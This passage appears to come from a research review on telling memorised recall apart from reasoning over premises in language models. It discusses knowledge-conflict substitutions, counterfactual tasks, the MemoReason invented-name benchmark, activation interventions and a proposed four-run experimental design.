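The third position is that memory and reasoning are two ends of a scale with no natural boundary. A learned pattern might work only for teachers, for all jobs, for anything colleagues share, or for any relation that a prompt defines. Hong and colleagues interpret the gradual spread of questions along their direction this way. But recall and inference could be distinct steps and the spread would still be gradual if questions combined them in different proportions, with some needing one recalled fact and three inferences and others the reverse. Jin, Luo and colleagues (2025), in *Disentangling Memory and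 Reasoning Ability in Large Language Models*, guide a model to mark each step of its answer as either recall or reasoning. This makes answers easier to check, but the researchers chose the boundary between the two, so the marks can't show whether a natural one exists.

If memory and reasoning differ only in degree, a premise effect can't be divided into amounts of each. An experimenter could still report how the effect changes as the content becomes less familiar, from the original prompt to a paraphrase, a made-up relation and a reversed rule.

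The stricter position is the most useful of the three for experiments, as long as the experimenter names the changes in advance. The first rightly allows patterns learned in training to count as reasoning, but it also includes patterns that ignore what the prompt states. The third may be true, and an experimenter who accepts it would run the same controls. On all three views, a premise effect measured only on the original prompt could come from copying, association or rule-following, so researchers should report it alongside the effects for the control prompts.

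## Do replaced premises and invented names separate the two better?

Removing a premise can leave a question that no longer makes sense. An experimenter can avoid this by changing what the premise states instead. The prompt then keeps its form and roughly its length, and with the right change, the answer the model memorised differs from the one that follows from the prompt.

### Premises that contradict memory

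In *Entity-Based Knowledge Conflicts in Question Answering*, Longpre, Perisetla and colleagues (2021) changed the answers in passages that accompany questions. One question is who the United States fought in the First World War. In the original passage, it declared war on Germany, and the altered copy replaces every "Germany" with "Taiwan". A model that answers from the passage should now give "Taiwan", while one that answers from memory will still give "Germany".

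They kept only the questions that a model had answered correctly with the original passage, and then calculated

memorisation ratio = original answers / (original answers + substitute answers)

The models were T5 models trained further on Natural Questions, a standard set of factual questions. The ratio was 29.5% on questions from that training set, 27.1% on new questions whose answers had occurred in it, and 1.5% on new questions whose answers hadn't. So the answers the models kept giving were mostly ones they had recently been trained to give. On questions whose answers were in the training set, the ratio rose from below 15% in the smallest, 60-million-parameter model to at least 50% in the largest, 11-billion-parameter one.

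The ratio ignores the many answers that match neither name. A model that gave the original answer 5% of the time, the substitute 45% and something else 50% would have a ratio of only 10%. The edit itself causes some of these other answers. When Longpre and colleagues replaced a name with another name for the same thing, such as "Simon Peter" for "Saint Peter", at least 15% of answers still matched neither, although some of those were further variants of the right name. Human graders judged 84% of the ordinary substitutions fluent, compared with 98% of the originals.

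Later results suggest that the ratio mostly reflects how the model was trained to treat passages. T5 models trained on less relevant passages ignored the altered ones more often, and adding altered passages to the training data cut the ratio from 27.1% to 1.9%. *Rich Knowledge Sources Bring Complex Knowledge Conflicts* (2022) found low ratios when a good search system supplied the passages, though 2% to 15% remained even when every passage was altered. *What LLMs Do in the Shadows* reports that Qwen3-8B preferred the passage's answer in 88% of cases on NQ-Swap, which uses the same kind of substitution.

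But answering "Taiwan" takes very little reasoning, because the model only has to find the words "declared war on" and copy what follows. A contradicting premise shows whether the model follows the prompt or its memorised knowledge, but a model that only copied from the prompt would get a perfect score.

### Changing the rules of a task

Copying doesn't help if the experimenter changes a rule instead of a fact. Wu, Qiu and colleagues (2023), in *Reasoning or Reciting?*, built 11 tasks of this kind. They treat each task as a function f_w(x) of an input x and a set of background assumptions w, and they change w. For example, 27 + 62 is 89 in ordinary arithmetic but 100 in base 9, where the digits stop at 8. Other tasks used a version of Python that numbers list items from one instead of zero, or chess with the knights and bishops swapped at the start.

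A model might fail only because it didn't understand the new rule. To check this, Wu and colleagues asked a much easier question under the same rule, such as which number follows a given one in base 9. GPT-4 usually passed these checks but still did much worse on the changed tasks than on the ordinary ones. It scored above chance on most of the changed tasks, so it had learned something more general than the ordinary version.

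Familiarity also affected accuracy within the changed tasks. All four models tested added more accurately in bases 8 and 16, which programmers use, than in bases 9 and 11. As the numbers got longer, GPT-4's accuracy fell much more slowly in base 10 than in the other bases. Giving GPT-4 up to 16 worked examples narrowed the gap but didn't close it. In a separate test of logical deduction, the models did better when the correct label matched what they believed about the conclusion. This pattern resembles the attestation bias McKenna and colleagues found.

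These models date from early 2023, so the sizes of the gaps are out of date, but such gaps are still hard to interpret. Wu and colleagues acknowledge that a changed task can simply be harder. A musician asked for the seventh note of "Twinkle Twinkle Little Star" in an unusual key might recall it in the usual key and then shift it, which takes two steps instead of one. A gap can also understate how much a model relies on memory, because nobody knows how often the "new" conditions appeared in training. Wu and colleagues conclude that reasoning and reciting can coexist on a continuum.

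### The same questions with invented names

MemoReason, a September 2026 benchmark by Tighidet and colleagues, tries to keep difficulty constant by changing the names and numbers in a document but not the rules. They point out that an earlier benchmark, CofCA, used different documents and questions for its real and invented material, so a difference in difficulty could explain the whole gap it found between the two.

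The researchers wrote 12 questions about the introduction of each of 100 Wikipedia articles on well-known topics, for a total of 1,200 tasks. An AI system drafted the annotations, and 15 people checked them, changing almost half of the question-and-answer pairs. Every replaceable name, date and number became a slot in a template. Rules kept each document consistent, so that, for example, the numbers of injured and dead still added up to the number of casualties. A program then filled each template in ten ways. In one copy, an invented place called Velanthor gains its freedom in 1938, and its Sovereign Pact Stability Council dates from 1949. One question is how many years separate the two events, and the answer is 11.

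The questions fall into four types: extractive (the document states the answer), arithmetic, temporal, and inference (other kinds of reasoning). For each type, some answers change with the replacements, some stay the same, and some questions have no answer in the document. The table gives accuracy over all questions, then two figures for reasoning questions whose answers change.

| Model | Real | Invented | Change on reasoning questions with changed answers | Repeat rate |
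|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 95.67% | 92.30% | −7.8 points | 2.0% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 93.67% | 90.28% | −8.0 | 1.3% |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 91.75% | 88.80% | −6.6 | 1.2% |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 90.75% | 87.65% | −7.0 | 2.2% |
| Qwen3.5-35B-A3B | 89.08% | 86.34% | −6.5 | 2.3% |
| Gemma-4-26B | 87.25% | 85.91% | −6.5 | 1.1% |
| OLMo-3-7B-Think | 80.92% | 75.61% | −8.1 | 1.0% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 78.25% | 76.88% | −6.6 | 3.2% |
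| OLMo-3-7B-Instruct | 69.25% | 66.42% | −7.8 | 2.5% |

The repeat rate, which Tighidet and colleagues call the shortcut rate, is meant to be the share of wrong answers to the invented versions that match the real-world answer. The overall gaps are smaller than the drops in the fourth column because only a quarter of the questions require reasoning and have changed answers. Inference questions usually had the largest drops. OLMo-3-7B-Instruct lost 15.7 points on them, the largest drop for any type of question. Drops on arithmetic questions ranged from 1.4 to 7.2 points.

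Replacement also turned some wrong answers into right ones. Claude got an invented version wrong in 5.51% of cases where it answered the real version correctly, and got the real version wrong in 2.07% of cases where it answered an invented version correctly. Overall, Claude did better with real names, but some of the changes reflect ordinary instability in its answers.

In a further test, Tighidet and colleagues replaced only some of the names and values. Most models were least accurate when 50% to 80% had been replaced. Claude's accuracy fell to 91.88% at 80% replacement and recovered to 92.30% at full replacement. A partly changed document contradicts what the model remembers about the real things still in it, which would explain the dip. But the recoveries were under one percentage point, and the researchers don't claim they are statistically significant.

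Written reasoning raised accuracy but did not close the gap between real and invented content. On reasoning questions, OLMo-3-7B-Think, which writes out its working, beat OLMo-3-7B-Instruct by 15.00 points with real content and 12.62 with invented content. In GPT-OSS-20B, accuracy with both kinds of content rose from low to medium reasoning effort and fell from medium to high. The gap was 3.10 points at low effort and about 4.4 at the other two levels, but this difference could be due to chance. A wider gap would fit Gekhman and colleagues' finding that written reasoning helps recall.

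### Could the models still be recalling answers?

Tighidet and colleagues conclude from the repeat rates of 1.0% to 3.2% that copying remembered answers isn't the main cause of the failures. This is reasonable for failures on invented documents, but it doesn't rule out that the models used recall to answer correctly on real ones.

Suppose a model can work out 85 of 100 answers from the document and remembers 10 of the other 15. It scores 95 with real names and 85 with invented ones. Its 15 failures on the invented versions would almost never match the real-world answers, because the prompt no longer contains anything to cue them. The repeat rate would therefore be close to zero, even though recall produced the whole 10-point gap.

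Accuracy can also miss recall. The same model might remember 60 of the 85 answers that it can work out from the document. It might recall those answers when the names are real and work them out when the names are invented, so its score on those questions wouldn't change. The gap therefore shows how much the models needed familiar content, and they may have used much more than they needed.

In a more informative check in the appendix, Tighidet and colleagues kept the real names and changed only the numbers and dates, so the names could still trigger recall. On this check, the imaginary model should give the remembered answer in 10 of its 15 failures, but the four real models had repeat rates of only 2.0% to 3.2%. This is fairly good evidence that the real models don't fall back on a remembered answer when their reasoning fails. They might still use a remembered answer when the document agrees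 with it, which this check can't detect.

These rates are also hard to interpret because they are averages over questions. According to the appendix, the calculation finds the rate for each question and then averages these rates, counting a question with no failures as zero. The main results seem to use the same method, since Claude's rate for extractive questions is 1.0% with 41 failures, and a single repeat among 41 failures would be 2.4%. For its reasoning questions, an average of 2.0% over 300 questions could correspond to anything from about 2% to 18% of its 325 failures, depending on whether the repeats fell on questions it rarely or always got wrong. In the check with real names, the range for Claude is about 3% to 28%. Recalled answers would be a minority of the failures even at the top of these ranges, so the conclusion still holds, but the published percentages may understate the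 number of repeats.

Invented names may also be harder for reasons unrelated to remembering facts. They usually take more tokens, a name like "Velanthor" could be a city or a country, and the model has to reproduce the name exactly when it is the answer. The questions whose answers stay the same partly test this explanation. If the invented documents were simply harder to read, accuracy should have fallen on these questions too, but among the reasoning questions it fell significantly in only three of the nine models.

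That result doesn't isolate recall as the cause, though. When the names were real, remembered facts should also have helped with questions whose answers were unchanged, but the large drops came where the answer was new. Even on extractive questions, where the document states the answer, all nine models did worse when the answer had changed, six of them significantly. Some of the gap may therefore come from the difficulty of producing an unfamiliar answer. This comparison is only a rough guide, because the questions with changed answers are not the same as those with unchanged answers.

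Changing the values can also contribute to the gap. On questions with unchanged answers, OLMo-3-7B-Instruct lost 3.78 points when only the names changed and a negligible 0.60 when only the values did. Qwen3.5-35B-A3B lost 4.45 points when only the values changed and 1.73 when only the names did, though the smaller drop could be chance. Tighidet and colleagues also counted how often each document's names occurred in OLMo-3-7B-Think's training data. If stronger memories caused the gap, documents with more common names should have had larger gaps, but the correlation was −0.10 and not significant. However, all the documents are about famous topics, so such a relationship would be hard to detect.

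### Changing the model's internal activity

Another approach changes the computation inside the model rather than the prompt. Yu, Merullo and Pavlick (2023), in *Characterizing Mechanisms for Factual Recall in Language Models*, used the false statement that the capital of Poland is London, which Fouilhé and colleagues later tried on many more models. Each attention head adds to a running total that the model finally converts into logits, so Yu and colleagues could calculate how much each of the 384 heads in Pythia-1.4b contributed to the logit for "Warsaw" relative to "London".

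Yu and colleagues found one attention head that consistently favoured the remembered capital. Multiplying part of its output by a negative number raised the share of answers that followed the prompt from 26% to 86.2%, and cut remembered answers from 43% to 4%. Strengthening the head had a smaller effect, raising remembered answers only to 50%. The head also favoured geographical words in general. When they applied the same change to a dataset with other kinds of facts, such as who developed a computer chip, both remembered and in-context answers became rarer and invalid answers more common. The head was used for recalling capitals, but adjusting it didn't work as a general way to control the use of memorised facts.

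The same attention head can also play different roles in different prompts. Li, Chen and Tong (2025), in *Taming Knowledge Conflicts in Language Models*, compared a single false sentence with a coherent paragraph supporting the same falsehood. With the single sentence, switching off any one of four heads in Gemma-2b raised the probability of the prompt's answer by 0.11 to 0.18. With the paragraph, switching off two of those heads lowered it, by 0.13 and 0.17.

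The heads' effects aren't additive either. With the paragraph in the prompt, the remembered answer had a probability of 0.03. Switching off the most useful head raised it to 0.12 and switching off the top three raised it to 0.24, but switching off the top ten raised it only to 0.14. Li and colleagues conclude that influential heads carry both memory and context, and that the balance depends on what earlier layers pass on. If so, looking inside the model won't necessarily reveal separate amounts for memory and context.

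Two newer studies look at directions in a model's internal numbers instead of attention heads. In *How Do Language Models Choose Between Context and Memory?*, Shih, Winnicki and Cao (2026) kept a claim fixed and varied only how authoritative its source was. They estimated the directions from prompts where the claim agreed with the model's memory. In prompts where the two conflicted, they then swapped the values along those directions between the high-authority and low-authority versions. This reproduced 30% to 68% of the shift in whether the models followed the claim or their memory, while control swaps reproduced almost none. A direction learned on a different task closed only 9% of the gap, against 57% for one learned on the same task.

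*What LLMs Do in the Shadows* scores a model's reliance on the context by the fraction of its internal vector's length that lies along directions with almost no direct effect on the output logits. It calls this fraction the Dark Matter Ratio, and measuring it takes only one run. To test whether these directions matter, the paper shuffles the components along them between positions in the prompt, in four middle-to-late layers. As a control, it shuffles other components, which does similar damage to the model's general ability to predict text.

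| Model and test | Unchanged | Control shuffled | Chosen directions shuffled |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B, passage contradicts memory (NQ-Swap) | 0.88 | 0.81 | 0.22 |
| Qwen3-8B, facts about cities, no passage | 1.00 | 0.83 | 0.99 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, passage contradicts memory (NQ-Swap) | 0.83 | 0.87 | 0.65 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, facts about cities, no passage | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

The figures are the share of examples in which the model preferred the passage's answer, or the true answer when there was no passage. In Qwen3-8B, the change severely disrupted the use of context and left recall almost intact. This is about as clean a separation as any experiment here has produced. The effect was much milder in Llama. Disrupting the use of context made the remembered answer more likely, but a wrong answer found in neither source became more likely by almost the same amount, so the change didn't specifically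 bring back the remembered answer. A similar change also stopped Qwen3-8B from repeating strings of random tokens. The ratio therefore tracks whether the model retrieves material from the prompt, and copying would raise it just as reasoning would.

These experiments test which parts of the computation produce an effect while the wording stays fixed, which changes to the prompt can't do. However, a shuffled or rescaled activation may be as unusual for the model as a masked word. Shih and colleagues reduce this risk by exchanging values that occur naturally. All four studies mainly test which of two stated or remembered facts a model will give, so they provide little evidence about whether it can derive a new one.

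### Crossing the premise with the names

MemoReason always shows the document, so it can't measure how much the document adds. An ordinary removal test measures that, but only for facts the model knows. An experimenter can combine the two by running every question four times, using real names with and without the premise, then invented names with and without it. This puts the earlier two-by-two table into practice, using invented names in place of a model that lacks the memory.

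An example prompt gives the premise "The Eiffel Tower opened in 1889 and the Empire State Building opened in 1931" and asks how many years passed between the two openings. The answer is 42. The invented version changes the names to the Velmar Tower and the Orsk Building but keeps the dates, so the calculation and the target stay the same. The log-odds scores below are made up.

| | No premise | With premise | Premise effect |
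|---|---|---|---|
| Real names | −0.5 (38%) | 2.5 (92%) | 3.0 |
| Invented names | −3.5 (3%) | 2.0 (88%) | 5.5 |
| Real minus invented | 3.0 | 0.5 | −2.5 |

The number in the bottom right corner is the difference of differences:

D = (real, premise − real, no premise) − (invented, premise − invented, no premise)

Here D = 3.0 − 5.5 = −2.5. It is negative because the premise and the familiar names are partly redundant, as in the earlier case. Familiar names add 3.0 when the prompt omits the dates but only 0.5 when it includes them. On the probability scale, the two premise effects are 0.55 and 0.85, so D is also negative.

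With real names, the premise effect is r + (m′ − m), as before: reasoning's contribution plus the change in memory's. With invented names there should be no relevant memory, so the effect is just the reasoning in that version, r*. Subtracting gives

D = (r − r*) + (m′ − m)

If the model reasons equally well about real and invented buildings, r and r* cancel, and D measures how much memory's contribution changes when the premise is added. The ordinary two-run comparison requires us to assume that this change is zero.

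The four runs can't show whether r and r* are equal. A handicap that lowers both invented scores by the same amount cancels out of D, but one that affects only how the model reads the premise remains. If the made-up names lower the model's score by 1.0 when it reads the dates, the score without that handicap would have been 3.0, the invented premise effect 6.5 and D −3.5. One way to look for such a handicap is to train a copy of the model on other texts about the Velmar Tower and the Orsk Building, leaving out their opening dates. If the score with the premise then rises, the names had been lowering it.

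Refusals could also distort the results, because a model may be more inclined to decline a question about a building it has never heard of. This would lower the score for invented buildings without the premise and inflate the effect. Comparing "42" with a rival such as "41" reduces this problem, as it did with "teacher" and "lawyer". The premise-free question about invented buildings also has to be unanswerable. Keeping the original years helps to match the difficulty, but a distinctive pair of dates could identify the real buildings once the premise is restored. Changing the years removes that clue but also changes the sum and the target.

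The design also needs more data than a single comparison does, because D combines the errors of four scores. If the percentages in the table were accuracies on 300 independent questions, the 95% margin of error for D would be about 7.5 percentage points, larger than most of the gaps in MemoReason. Using the same questions in all four runs should reduce this margin. Using several invented versions of each question would keep the result from depending on one odd name. The error estimate should resample whole documents, as Tighidet and colleagues do, because a model tends to get questions about the same document right or wrong together.

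Du and colleagues came close to this design when they compared how far added sentences moved a model's answers about real and invented entities. But their score doesn't show which way the answers moved, and a model could answer their questions by repeating the added sentence.

Even in a well-run version of the experiment, learned patterns and copying still affect the results in both rows. The invented-name effect of 5.5 is what the premise adds when the model can't recall the facts, whether the model reasons from the premise, copies from it or follows a learned pattern. The experimenter therefore still needs control prompts like the "never met" one, and should run them with both sets of names.
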